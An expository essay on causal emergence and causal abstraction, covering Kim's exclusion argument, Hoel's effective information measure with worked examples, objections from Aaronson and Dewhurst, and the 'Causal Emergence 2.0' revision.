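# Causal Emergence and Causal Abstraction: Two Accounts of Which Level of Description Is Real

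## Levels of description and what it means to call one real

Causal emergence and causal abstraction are two accounts of how a coarse description of a system relates to a fine one, and of when the coarse description picks out something real. Causal emergence comes from the science of consciousness, where researchers ask whether causation in the brain occurs at the scale of single neurons or at some larger scale. Causal abstraction comes from computer science, and researchers now use it in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. Both address the older philosophical question of whether a temperature, a belief or a goal can cause anything if the smallest parts of a system already determine everything it does.

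### A room at two scales

A thermostat switches on a heater when the air in a room falls below 19°C. One could describe that air by the position and velocity of every molecule (about 10²⁷ in an ordinary room) or by a single number, the temperature. The molecular description is the microscale, the finest description under study. The temperature belongs to a macroscale, which is any coarser description built from the microscale. These labels are relative, so for a physicist who starts from electrons and nuclei, molecules belong to a macroscale.

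Coarse-graining turns a fine description into a coarse one by sorting the microstates, here the complete molecular arrangements, into groups and treating each group as one macrostate. Every arrangement with a certain average energy of motion goes into the group "18°C". One can then group the temperatures too, calling everything below 19°C "cold" and the rest "warm". This last distinction is the only thing about the molecules that affects the thermostat's behaviour.

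Temperature supervenes on the molecules, meaning that two rooms cannot differ in temperature unless their molecules also differ. Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience*, describes the general pattern as no difference in one respect without a difference in another. Philosophers usually mean it to run one way only, as it does here, since two rooms at 18°C can differ in almost every molecule. Any macroscale that comes from coarse-graining automatically supervenes on its microscale, because each microstate falls into exactly one group. Supervenience is therefore a weak test. Whether the left half of the room holds an odd or an even number of molecules also supervenes on the molecules, but it would be a poor basis for a science. Bennett adds that supervenience leaves open why the pattern holds, and that it can run in both directions, as it does between a circle's area and its radius.

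Multiple realisation is the converse fact that different lower-level states can underlie the same higher-level state. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, requires the realisers to differ in relevant ways, and gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on structures called mushroom bodies in bees. Thermostats also qualify, since one model uses a strip of two metals that bends and another uses an electronic sensor. Two arrangements of air molecules at 18°C differ in a much less significant way, but the arguments about causation apply equally to them.

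There is still dispute about how common the stronger kind is. In one experiment, researchers redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the animals could still see to some degree. Polger reports that sceptics have two objections: the ferrets saw much worse than normal ones, and their auditory cortex had grown some of the anatomy of visual cortex. On that reading, the experiment doesn't clearly show the same ability in different tissue.

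### Interventions and the models that predict them

A falling barometer predicts a storm because low air pressure causes both. Pushing the needle down by hand does not make a storm more likely. Such a push is an intervention, which sets a variable to a value from outside the system and is written do(X = x). In symbols, P(storm | needle = low) is higher than P(storm), but P(storm | do(needle = low)) equals P(storm).

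The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the change to a variable as "surgical". The change cuts the variable off from its usual causes and may influence the effect only through that variable. A drug trial fails this requirement if being given a pill cheers patients up and their better mood speeds their recovery.

An intervention on a macroscale variable can be ambiguous. For example, do(temperature = 17°C) does not specify which of the countless arrangements at 17°C the air should take. This doesn't affect the outcome if all of them switch the heater on, but if only some do, the outcome depends on how likely each arrangement is, and someone has to supply those probabilities.

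One way to record what follows from what is a transition matrix, a table that gives the probability of each next state for each present state. With invented figures, the room might have this one:

| State now | Cold in ten minutes | Warm in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Warm | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Each row adds up to 1. Read causally, the top row gives what to expect after someone makes the room cold.

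A structural causal model does the job with equations instead. It has a set of variables, and a function for each that computes its value from the values of its direct causes:

- Heater = 1 if Temperature is below 19, otherwise 0
- Later temperature = Temperature − 1 + 3 × Heater

If the room starts at 17°C, the heater comes on and the room reaches 19°C. To represent do(Heater = 0), we replace the first equation with "Heater = 0" and leave the second alone. With this change, the room falls to 16°C. The starting temperature stays at 17°C because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains, an intervention on a variable affects only what depends on that variable.

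The two formats suit different systems. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* that a transition matrix describes change over time and can represent loops, such as a heater that warms the room until the warm room shuts it off. Structural causal models usually leave time out and forbid loops. Giving each moment its own variable, such as "later temperature" above, solves both problems. Work on causal emergence mostly uses transition matrices, while causal abstraction uses structural causal models, so comparing the two requires translating between the formats.

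The same vocabulary applies to artificial neural networks, which are calculations arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple function to the sums and sends the results to the next layer. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. A feature is a property of the input or task, such as "this sentence is in French", that researchers say some part of the activations represents. That part may be a single unit or a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of many units. Activations and weights make up the microscale, and features belong to a macroscale. Networks are convenient to study because an experimenter can overwrite any activation and rerun the rest of the calculation, which nobody can do with the molecules in a room.

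### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made the best-known argument against higher-level causes. He aimed it at non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental properties cause behaviour and depend on physical properties but aren't identical to them. The argument applies to the thermostat as follows.

1. The temperature is not identical with the molecular arrangement that realises it, since other arrangements would have given the same temperature.
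2. The temperature supervenes on the arrangement.
3. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. Some arrangement of molecules was therefore enough, by itself, to make the heater switch on.
4. If one property is sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it causes that effect.
5. So the temperature did not cause the heater to switch on.

Replace "temperature" with "intention" and "arrangement of molecules" with "pattern of neural firing", and the conclusion is that intentions never move anybody's arm.

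Philosophers call the third premise completeness and the fourth the exclusion principle. The exclusion principle is motivated by a worry about overdetermination, where two causes are each enough for one effect, as when two marksmen hit the same target at once. That happens now and then, but Kim called it "absurd" to suppose it happens every time a person acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* gives the reply that the marksmen's hitting the target together is a coincidence because they are independent, whereas the temperature and the molecules are not. When a man steps on someone's toe, he and his foot both cause the pain, and nobody thinks that only one of them can be a cause.

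Others reject the first premise. They hold that there is no single property of pain, only pain-in-humans, pain-in-octopuses and so on, each identical with its own physical realiser. Each of these properties can again be a cause, but the view implies that a human and an octopus in pain have no property of pain in common.

The argument also casts doubt on the causal role of any multiply realisable property, not just mental ones, and that includes most of the properties studied in biology, geology and meteorology. Some philosophers find this reassuring, because an argument that rules out so many causes is probably mistaken. Others answer that the causal claims of those sciences were never beyond question. The thermostat example supports the first view, because it is hard to believe that cold air never switched on a heater. But it does not show where the mistake is, and no experiment can find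 it directly, since nobody can change the temperature while holding every molecule fixed.

### Causes that fit their effects

The reply that bears most on both programmes goes back to Stephen Yablo's 1992 work. In his example, a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck at red things and nothing else, and she pecks at a scarlet card. The card's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, so the exclusion principle favours that as the cause. Yablo instead chose the card's being red, because he held that a cause should be proportional to its effect, neither too detailed nor too coarse. Citing scarlet wrongly suggests that Sophie would have ignored a crimson card, while citing the card's having some colour or other is too broad, since she ignores blue.

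List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turn this into a definition. A property F makes a difference to G when two conditions hold:

- in every relevantly similar situation with F, G is present;
- in every relevantly similar situation without F, G is absent.

Suppose a drug cures patients at doses of 150mg or more, and a patient who took exactly 150mg recovers. "More than 50mg" fails the first condition, because patients on 100mg stay ill. "Exactly 150mg" fails the second, because patients on 200mg also recover. "At least 150mg" meets both. In the same way, the heater came on because the air was below 19°C, not because the air's molecules were in one exact arrangement.

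List and Menzies take their neural example from Richard Andersen's laboratory at Caltech, whose team recorded single neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. From average firing rates, a program predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for with 67.5% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many different sequences of firing produce the same average rate. If the monkey would still have reached for the same target under a slightly different sequence, then the intention made the difference, not the particular sequence. List and Menzies use the term downwards exclusion for cases like this, in which the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one.

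The higher-level property is not always the cause. If Sophie had learned to peck only at crimson, the cause would be crimson, not red. In other cases both levels matter, because the effect depends on exactly how the higher-level state came about. Which level contains the causes therefore varies from system to system and has to be checked for each one.

Kim's answer was that by causation he meant production, in which one thing actually brings another about. He thought this a stronger relation than a pattern of what would have happened otherwise. List and Menzies respond that nobody has explained production clearly, and that sufficiency alone can't replace it, because a man's taking a contraceptive pill is sufficient for his not getting pregnant but has nothing to do with it. Their response doesn't refute Kim, but it leaves him needing to explain what production is. Structural causal models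 assume that causation is difference-making, so a reader who shares Kim's notion can accept all their results and still deny that the macroscale produces anything.

The phrase "relevantly similar" is a weaker point in the account. The verdict for red assumes that if the card had not been scarlet, it would have been another shade of red. But if the experimenter's only other card was blue, there would have been no peck without the scarlet card, so scarlet does make a difference. The answer depends on which alternatives one considers, and anyone measuring causal strength makes the same choice when assigning probabilities to interventions.

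Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober raised another objection. They considered a quantity Y that is 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. If X is 3, it seems plainly true that X's being 3 caused Y to be 6, even though 22 would have had the same effect. James Woodward, in *Proportionality* (The Brains Blog, 2021), grants the point and adopts a more modest position. A causal claim can assert a dependence that does not exist, as "any coloured card makes Sophie peck" does, or leave out dependences that do exist, as "scarlet made her peck" does. The second fault comes in degrees and does not make a claim false.

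Woodward's version is easier to defend, but it supports the macroscale less strongly. A complete list of molecular arrangements, with the heater's response to each, would leave out no dependence. If omission is the only test, the list does as well as the temperature, so the case for temperature has to rest on something else, such as brevity or causal strength.

None of these replies requires new forces acting on the molecules from above. Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, distinguishes weak emergence, which is compatible with everything being physical, from strong emergence, which is not. Proportionality does not require strong emergence. Gallow, in *The Emergence of Causation*, defends a similarly modest "causal emergentism", on which a higher-level event can cause another even when the low-level events that realise them are not related as cause and effect. All facts might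 still reduce to microphysical ones. Causal emergentism is a thesis about what causation is, unlike the theory of causal emergence, which is a way of measuring it.

### Three senses of "real"

People who agree on all the facts about a thermostat can still disagree about whether its macroscale is real, because "real" can mean at least three things.

In the weakest sense, a level is real if it is a valid description, meaning that it correctly predicts what interventions do. If the air is set to 17°C, the heater comes on as the temperature model predicts, whatever the arrangement of molecules. Causal abstraction uses this sense of "real". Its central requirement is consistency between models. Intervening on the fine model and then translating the result must give the same outcome as translating first and then intervening on the coarse model. Many levels of one system can be valid at once, so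 validity doesn't single out one of them. Kim could also accept this sense, since a temperature that causes nothing may still reliably predict what the heater will do.

A stronger claim is that a level makes a causal contribution, meaning that it adds causal strength not found below. If ten switches are each wired to their own lamp, the number of switches that are on perfectly predicts the number of lit lamps, so the count is a valid description. But each switch already controls its lamp without fail, so counting them adds no strength. Causal emergence concerns cases where coarse-graining does add strength. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his collaborators devised the original test, which Yuan and colleagues describe as a comparison of effective information, a measure of causal influence, at the microscale and the macroscale. A higher score at the macroscale is a fact about difference-making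 and doesn't establish whether there is also production in Kim's sense.

The most demanding claim is that a level exists intrinsically, meaning that it is the only grain (size of unit in space and time) at which the system exists for itself and not merely for someone describing it. Proponents of integrated information theory (IIT), which identifies consciousness with irreducible cause-effect power, make this claim. An engineer may describe a brain in molecules, neurons or whole regions as the job requires, but according to IIT the brain exists for itself only at the grain with the most integrated information. Proponents therefore still hold that one level excludes the rest, but they allow that level to be a coarse one.

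## Effective information and how a coarser level can have stronger causes

To test whether coarse-graining adds causal strength, we need a measure of causal strength that works at any scale. In 2013, Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, the neuroscientist who originated IIT, chose effective information (EI) for this purpose. Their paper is also the first chapter of Hoel's thesis, *Brain Organization and Information Integration* (2016). Tononi and Olaf Sporns had introduced EI in 2003 to assess how strongly one part of a system influences another.

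### Causal strength in bits

EI combines two entropies. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, with the formula H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each outcome. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin toss has 1, and four equally likely outcomes have 2. A coin that lands heads three times in four has only 0.81 bits, because its result is easier to guess than a fair coin's.

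Suppose an experimenter sets a system to each of its n states equally often and records the state that follows. Each row of the transition matrix gives the effects of one intervention, and the average of the rows gives the effects of the whole series. Then:

EI = H(average row) − average H(row)

The first term is the uncertainty about the next state before we know which intervention took place, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once we know. The difference is the information that a cause provides about its effect, called their mutual information. *The emergence of informative higher scales in complex networks* (2019) extends the formula to networks by replacing each row with the weights of a node's outgoing connections.

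If four states each lead to a different state, EI is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If each state is equally likely to lead to any of the four, EI is 2 − 2 = 0. EI is also 0 if all four lead to the same state, because both terms are 0. Whenever EI is 0, the experimenter's choice of state has no effect on which state comes next.

The intervention distribution is uniform because EI is meant to measure how causes are connected to effects, not how often the causes occur. In *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory*, Hoel (2017) gives the example of a light switch, whose connection to the bulb stays the same however often it is used. He compares the uniform distribution to randomly assigning patients in a trial. Yuan and colleagues add that a uniform distribution makes EI depend only on the transition matrix. Critics object to using a uniform distribution, and a later version of the theory measures causal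 emergence with a different score.

### Determinism, degeneracy and size

EI can be low because effects are unpredictable or because different causes have the same effects. Two coefficients separate these faults:

- Determinism = 1 − average H(row) / log₂ n
- Degeneracy = 1 − H(average row) / log₂ n

Determinism is 1 when every intervention has one certain effect and 0 when every effect is random. Degeneracy is 1 when all interventions lead to the same state and 0 when every next state is equally likely overall. Subtracting one from the other and multiplying by log₂ n gives back the original formula:

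EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n

Hoel calls the difference in brackets effectiveness. The factor log₂ n reflects the system's size. An on/off switch that controls a bulb perfectly has an EI of 1 bit, while a dial with 256 settings that controls 256 levels of brightness has 8 bits. Both have an effectiveness of 1, but the dial offers more control.

The microscale always has more states than any macroscale built from it, so its size is larger. A macroscale can have a higher EI only if coarse-graining raises effectiveness by a larger factor than it reduces size.

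### Two systems with four states

Hoel uses two small systems to show how a coarser level can have stronger causes. Both systems always stay in state 4 once they are in it, and they differ only in their transitions from the other states.

| State now | Next state in the noisy system | Next state in the deterministic system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 or 3, each with probability 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2 or 3, each with probability 1/3 | 1 |
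| 3 | 1, 2 or 3, each with probability 1/3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the noisy system, the average row is (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4), which has an entropy of 2 bits. The rows for states 1 to 3 each have an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, and the row for state 4 has an entropy of 0. The average entropy of the four rows is (3 × 1.585) / 4 = 1.189 bits, so EI is 2 − 1.189 = 0.811 bits.

In the deterministic system, every row has an entropy of 0. The average row is (3/4, 0, 0, 1/4), because three of the four interventions lead to state 1. Its entropy is 0.811 bits, the same as the lopsided coin's, so EI is 0.811 − 0 = 0.811 bits.

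We can group states 1 to 3 into a macrostate A and call state 4 macrostate B. Like setting a room's temperature, do(A) does not specify a microstate. Hoel averages over the microstates in the group, so do(A) means do(1), do(2) or do(3) with probability 1/3 each. In both systems, A then always leads to A, and B to B. With do(A) and do(B) equally likely, the average row is (1/2, 1/2) and EI is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, a gain of 0.19 bits over the microstate description.

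| Description | log₂ n | Determinism | Degeneracy | EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy system, microscale | 2 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Deterministic system, microscale | 2 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Either system, macroscale | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Grouping halves the size of both systems but raises their effectiveness from 0.41 to 1. The gain in the noisy system comes entirely from removing noise, since the macroscale no longer distinguishes which of states 1 to 3 comes next. The deterministic system has no noise to remove, so its gain comes from merging causes whose effects overlap, much as "red" merges the shades that all make Sophie the pigeon peck.

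The two microscales have the same EI because, in both systems, the next state reveals only whether the present state is state 4. When the experimenter chooses all four microstates equally often, state 4 receives a quarter of the interventions, and learning whether the present state is state 4 provides 0.81 bits on average. When the experimenter chooses A and B equally often, learning which one was chosen provides 1 bit. The system behaves as before, and EI is higher because state 4 now receives half of the interventions.

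The gap can be much wider than 0.19 bits. Hoel considers larger versions of the noisy system, in which all states but one move at random among themselves. As the number of states grows, the microscale's EI approaches 0, while the macroscale's EI stays at 1 bit. The grouped states also don't have to behave identically. In one of his eight-state examples, seven states move among themselves with different probabilities, and grouping all seven still gives the highest EI.

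### Searching for the best grouping

In the noisy system, ten of the 15 ways to group the four states give a lower EI than the microscale. The 15 include keeping all the states separate and merging them all. Merging only states 1 and 2 gives 0.92 bits, and merging states 1 to 3 gives the maximum of 1 bit. Pairing 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 gives only 0.08 bits, because it groups the state that the system never leaves with one that it can leave.

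For each of several small networks, Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi searched all permissible groupings and selected the one with the highest EI. A grouping was permissible only if it ignored which element inside a group was in which state. For a pair of on/off elements, they could group 00, 01 and 10 as "off" and treat 11 as "on", but they could not separate 01 from 10, because that requires knowing which element is on.

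One of their networks consisted of four noisy AND gates, each of which tends to switch on only when both inputs are on. Its 16 microstates had an EI of 1.15 bits out of a possible 4. Merging the gates into two pairs raised this to 1.55 bits, and 91% of the improvement in effectiveness came from reducing noise. In a network of six AND gates without noise, merging pairs raised EI from 2.43 to 3 bits by removing overlap.

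A coarser description can group time steps as well as elements. In one example, nine neuron-like elements responded to bursts of activity that lasted two time steps, so looking at one step at a time missed most of what was happening. Treating the elements as three groups and each pair of time steps as one raised effective information (EI) from 0.59 to 3.51 bits.

Searching every grouping soon becomes impractical. Without restrictions, eight states allow 4,140 groupings and 16 states allow more than ten billion. *Quantifying emergent complexity* points out that most of these are poor descriptions, like a random grouping of a computer's logic gates. *Finding the right scale of a network* (2019) offers a shortcut that uses spectral clustering, a standard method for grouping a network's nodes by their connections. Such shortcuts make larger networks manageable but may miss the grouping with the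 highest EI.

### The analogy with error-correcting codes

To explain how discarding detail can increase information, Hoel draws on the work of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, on sending messages through noisy channels. He treats a system's present state as the signal sent and its next state as the signal received.

The four states of the noisy system can stand for the messages 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each use of the channel then sends 2 bits, but a receiver who sees state 2 can't tell whether the sender chose state 1, 2 or 3. On average, 1.19 of the 2 bits are lost. If states 1 to 3 all stand for 0 and state 4 stands for 1, each use sends only 1 bit, but that bit always arrives. In the 2016 preprint of the same paper, Hoel compares the two codes on a 12-bit message. The first code takes six uses of the channel and will probably produce many errors, while the second takes 12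 uses and produces none.

The second code tolerates noise because the signals that noise can confuse all mean the same thing. Hoel argues that a macroscale makes causes tolerant of noise in the same way. Shannon showed that every channel has a capacity, the most information it can carry reliably per use, and that reaching it depends on how often the sender uses each signal. This channel has a capacity of 1 bit, but using all four states equally often conveys only 0.81 bits. Grouping states changes how often each one is used, which allows the channel to reach its full capacity.

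The parallel also explains when causal emergence is impossible. If a uniform distribution over microstates already achieves the capacity, no grouping can improve on it. This happens, for example, when each state leads with certainty to a different state.

Coarse-graining permits only certain intervention distributions, so its highest EI may be below the channel's capacity. Hoel gets closer to capacity by also allowing models that leave states out. In one eight-state system, six states each lead to any of the eight with equal probability, and the other two always lead to themselves. The full system has an EI of 0.63 bits, but a model of the last two states alone has 1 bit. Such a model is a "macroscale" in a looser sense than a grouping of states, and it is harder to accept as a level of the system because it gives no prediction when the system starts in one of the six omitted states.

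### From a higher score to a real cause

Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi conclude that the level with the highest EI has the most causal power. They accept supervenience and Kim's principle that the same effect cannot have causes at two levels. In their view, the cause is at the level with the most causal power, which is not necessarily the lowest. When EI peaks at a macroscale, the macroscale "supersedes" the microscale as the cause. List and Menzies' downwards exclusion has a similar result, but they reach it through counterfactuals rather than by comparing causal strength.

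Hoel applies this to people. He told Quanta Magazine, for *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017), that causal emergence is a way of claiming that "your agent description is really real." He meant a description of a person in terms of intentions and goals instead of atoms.

None of this involves new laws of nature, and one can always break a macro mechanism down into its micro mechanisms. In the four-state systems, the original transition matrix already covers everything that happens at the macroscale. Hoel adds that his theory is compatible with genuinely new higher-level laws but doesn't require them. The theory also leaves scientists free to study a system at whatever level they find useful.

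The inference from a higher EI to the claim that only the macroscale is a cause depends on the exclusion principle. Someone who rejects that principle can accept all the EI values above and still count both levels as causes, one stronger than the other. The conclusion also depends on what the lowest level of physics is like. If each fundamental state leads with certainty to a state that no other leads to, no macroscale can have a higher EI than the complete microscale. Hoel considers it an open question whether physics works this way. He notes that any system that isn't isolated is exposed to outside noise, so the theory could still identify the best level for a brain or a cell.

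### Other measures of causation

A gain in EI would mean less if it depended on EI's particular formula. *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2022) therefore examines more than a dozen measures of causation from fields such as philosophy, psychology and statistics. A revised version appeared as *Consilience in Causation* (2025).

Most of the measures combine two quantities. Sufficiency is the probability of the effect given the cause, and necessity is the probability that the effect fails to occur given some other cause. The philosopher Ellery Eells's measure, for example, is the probability of the effect given the cause minus its probability given the alternatives. In the noisy system, noise reduces sufficiency. State 1 leads to state 2 with probability 1/3, and the other three states lead there with an average probability of 2/9, so the strength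 is 1/9. In the deterministic system, state 1 always leads to state 1, but overlap reduces necessity because the alternatives lead there two times in three, so the strength is 1/3. Grouping the states restores both sufficiency and necessity. At the macroscale, A always leads to A and B never does, so the strength is 1.

For their main test, Comolatti and Hoel simulated a system with 16 microstates in two groups of eight. It always jumped from one group to the other, and they varied how random the jumps were and how often different states led to the same state. At the macroscale, the system alternated between ON and OFF. They applied each measure to a likely jump, to an unlikely jump and to the average over all jumps. They repeated the calculations with three intervention distributions: a uniform one, one that matched how often the system visits each state in the long run, and one limited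 to states similar to the actual state.

Every measure showed causal emergence under at least some of these conditions, and the gains were largest when the microscale had a lot of noise and overlap. EI was the most conservative measure. Gains also appeared when the two groups differed in size and, for most measures, in a network of noisy logic gates. The microscale generally scored higher than the macroscale when its dynamics were deterministic and reversible, meaning that each state had only one possible predecessor.

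The main simulation made gains easy to find because its macroscale was perfectly deterministic and free of overlap at every setting. Any measure that penalises indeterminism and overlap will score such a macroscale higher than a microscale that has them. The agreement among the measures is also weaker evidence than their number suggests, since most share the same two components and some turned out to be identical. The study shows that the gain also appears with measures other than EI, but it does not show how often natural systems have such a macroscale.

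In one notable exception, the gain disappeared when Comolatti and Hoel calculated the average EI with the long-run distribution. EI is then the mutual information between present and next states, which coarse-graining cannot increase. They reply that mutual information is a poor measure of causation. For example, it is zero in a ring of elements that copy one another and are all in the same state, even though each element controls the next. This is a good reason not to rely on observed frequencies alone, but the average gain in EI still depends on changing how often each microstate is chosen, as when state 4's share of the interventions rose from a quarter to a half.

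## Objections to effective information and the revised theory

### The choice of interventions

The best-known objection starts from the fact that the gain in EI depends on how often the experimenter chooses each microstate. In his ironically titled June 2017 blog post, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered a system with eight states. States 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and state 8 leads to itself. Choosing the eight states equally often gives an EI of 0.54 bits. Grouping states 1 to 7 as A, calling state 8 B, and choosing A and B equally often gives 1 bit. Aaronson thinks the difference is just "a normalization issue".

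A uniform distribution over the eight microstates makes A seven times as likely as B, so the two figures come from different experiments. Aaronson wants both levels to use the same experiment, with the macroscale's distribution derived from the microscale's. The gain then disappears, because the microstate determines the macrostate but not the other way round. The general result, that processing a signal can't increase the information it carries about something else, is called the data processing inequality.

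The four-state systems from the previous section behave the same way. If the experimenter chooses states 1 to 4 equally often, A receives three quarters of the interventions and the macroscale's effective information falls from 1 bit to 0.81, the same as the microscale's. If the experimenter instead chooses A and B equally often, dividing A's interventions evenly among states 1 to 3, the microscale's effective information rises to 1 bit, the same as the macroscale's.

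*A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (2026) contains a similar check. In its example, two on/off elements stay at 00 if they start there and move to 11 from any other state. The four states have an EI of 0.811 bits, and grouping them by how many elements are on raises this to 0.918 bits. But weighting the four original states as the grouped description does also gives 0.918 bits. The gain therefore "implies no information absent from the detailed state".

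In *A primer on causal emergence*, Hoel (2021) rejects the idea that both scales should share one experiment, though he doesn't dispute the arithmetic. Suppose more arrangements of atoms correspond to a light switch being up than to its being down. Under Aaronson's rule, a scientist would have to test "up" more often, and the measured strength of the connection between switch and bulb would depend on a count of atoms. Hoel also objects to imposing the macroscale's distribution on the microscale, because the experimenter would then be treating microstates as if they were already grouped. For example, if a macroscale model leaves out one of four elements, sharing its interventions means leaving that element out of the microscale too, so the result is no longer the microscale. He adds that real experiments randomise at the level they study, as when a cancer trial randomly assigns treatments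 rather than the molecular arrangements inside each tumour.

Hoel had sent Aaronson a five-page reply in 2017, and Aaronson stood by his objection. Hoel's argument is convincing as advice on how to study a light switch, but it is weaker as a defence of comparing levels, because the number of microstates still affects the microscale's EI and therefore his comparison. Suppose a closer look at the deterministic four-state system shows that state 4 is three states, which differ only in a detail that affects nothing, and that all three lead to the same one of them. There are now six microstates, three in each group, and the microscale and macroscale both have an EI of 1 bit. A causally irrelevant detail has therefore removed the causal emergence.

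Hoel thinks a better objection is that EI may not be the right measure of causation. He concedes in the primer that nobody has proved it to be the best or the only suitable one.

Aaronson also complains that the theory claims nothing a reductionist would reject. He accepts both that he scratched his nose because it itched and that physics fully determines what the particles in his nose do, at least in terms of probabilities. Explaining how the two fit together requires a great deal of science, but he sees no contradiction. Simon DeDeo, an information theorist, disagreed in Quanta Magazine. He holds that desires and beliefs are the real causes, and that a more detailed description "would actually miss those causes." Both think explanations in terms of desires are good, but they disagree about whether the detailed description leaves anything out. EI can't settle that disagreement while its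 result depends on which experiments one compares.

### Causal power or causal explanation

Someone who accepts uniform interventions at every level can still doubt what the gain in effective information represents. The philosopher Joe Dewhurst (2021) argues in *Causal emergence from effective information: Neither causal nor emergent?* that this gain supports only epistemic emergence, which concerns what we can predict and explain, and not ontological emergence, which would require new properties or powers in the system itself. The article's preprint, *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (2020), sets out the argument in full.

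EI relies on interventionism, the view that X causes Y if intervening on X would change Y. Dewhurst points out that Woodward's version of this view is mainly about how scientists find and use causes, not what causation ultimately is. When we group microstates, we decide to treat certain outcomes as equivalent, so our interventions produce "the same" outcome more reliably. This makes for a better causal explanation, but Dewhurst sees no reason to infer that the macroscale has a causal power the microscale lacks.

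Dewhurst also considers what follows if interventionism does describe causal powers. Macroscale interventions are then "fat-handed", meaning that they change more than the variable they target. Nobody can set a room's temperature without also changing the motion of its molecules, and those molecules act on the thermostat. Such an intervention isn't surgical in the sense that interventionists require. He adds that if EI measured an increase in causal power, something should also change at the microscale, which has undergone the same intervention, but only the description has changed. He grants that philosophers still debate whether fat-handedness is a serious problem.

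Dewhurst classes macroscales as real patterns, a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, rather than as inventions. On the definition he adopts from Don Ross and James Ladyman, a real pattern must support predictions from some physically possible point of view, encode information about a system more efficiently than a state-by-state list, and capture something that an observer with that point of view could not otherwise track. Temperature plausibly qualifies. It is an objective matter which encoding is more efficient, and Dewhurst credits Hoel with a formal method for finding real patterns.

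In *Quantifying emergent complexity*, Hoel replies that prediction is not causation. Someone who knew the position and motion of every particle in a room could predict that a thermostat will read 20°C. But while the temperature was necessary for that reading, the exact arrangement of particles wasn't, since many others would have produced it. Similarly, a signal to a neuron may be sufficient to make it fire, but random noise means the signal isn't sufficient for any exact exchange of ions.

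These examples show that a macroscale can identify which differences matter, as well as shorten a description. They don't answer Dewhurst's complaint, because they don't show that the macroscale has a power of its own. Comolatti and Hoel mention the charge that EI captures only "explanatory" causation, and respond that many other measures also give higher values at a macroscale. But they allow that a higher value may mean more causal work, more information or more explanation, depending on the measure. Dewhurst could accept all of that. He says that if causation is nothing more than such informational relationships, weak emergence may be all that anyone needs. The disagreement is close to the one between Kim and his critics over whether causes produce their effects in some further sense.

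### A single winning level

Another objection is to the conclusion that the level with the highest EI supersedes all the others. In the noisy four-state system, merging only states 1 and 2 gives a higher EI than the microscale. The first version of the theory gives no weight to this improvement, because merging state 3 as well raises EI further. It also excludes the microscale as a cause, even though every macroscale is built from it.

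Many systems seem to work at several levels at once. Neuroscientists describe the brain in terms of neurons, of small columns of neurons and of whole regions, and engineers describe a computer in terms of circuits, machine code and an operating system. If two of these levels had nearly the same EI, a slight change in noise could mean that the level previously counted as the only cause no longer counted as a cause.

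Hoel came to share this concern. In *I figured out how to engineer emergence* (2025), he wrote that it had bothered him that the original theory picked out just one macroscale. He found it especially odd that the theory could exclude the microscale even when grouping states lost real differences in how they behaved. In *Now published*, his announcement of a revised theory, he acknowledged "holes and flaws" in the original mathematics and named EI as a particular source of doubt.

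### Causal emergence 2.0

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) replaced the search for a single best level with a method that measures what each level adds. The journal *Patterns* published the final version in January 2026.

The revision starts from sufficiency and necessity, the two components that most measures of causation share, and Hoel averages each over all the transitions in a system. Determinism and degeneracy are the corresponding quantities based on entropy, with low degeneracy playing the role of high necessity. He combines them into a causal primitives score (CP):

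CP = determinism − degeneracy

CP is the same quantity as effectiveness in the first version of the theory, EI divided by log₂ n. Because CP leaves out size, it can be used to compare levels with different numbers of states, but it no longer reflects how much control a level offers.

The method then has five steps:

1. Calculate CP for the microscale.
2. List the possible groupings, discard any that misrepresent the system's behaviour over time, and calculate CP for the rest.
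3. Take the grouping with the highest CP as the endpoint. If there is a tie, choose the one that merges the fewest states.
4. Find the longest path from the microscale to the endpoint, where each step merges groups from the step before.
5. Record how much CP rises at each step. The total rise is the degree of causal emergence.

In the second step, Hoel checks the grouping by starting an imaginary walker in each state and comparing where it is likely to go over five time steps at the microscale and the macroscale. He discards the grouping if the two differ at all.

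His main example has eight states, numbered 0 to 7. States 4 to 7 have identical transition probabilities and lead only to one another, while each of the other four has one certain effect of its own. The next state reveals which of states 0 to 3 the system was in, or else that it was somewhere in the group 4 to 7. That is worth 2 bits out of a possible 3, so CP is two thirds, which Hoel writes as 0.66. The definitions give these values as the group forms:

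| States merged | States left | EI in bits | CP | Gain in CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2.00 | 0.67 | |
| 4 and 5 | 7 | 2.13 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 6 | 2.25 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| 4, 5, 6 and 7 | 5 | 2.32 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

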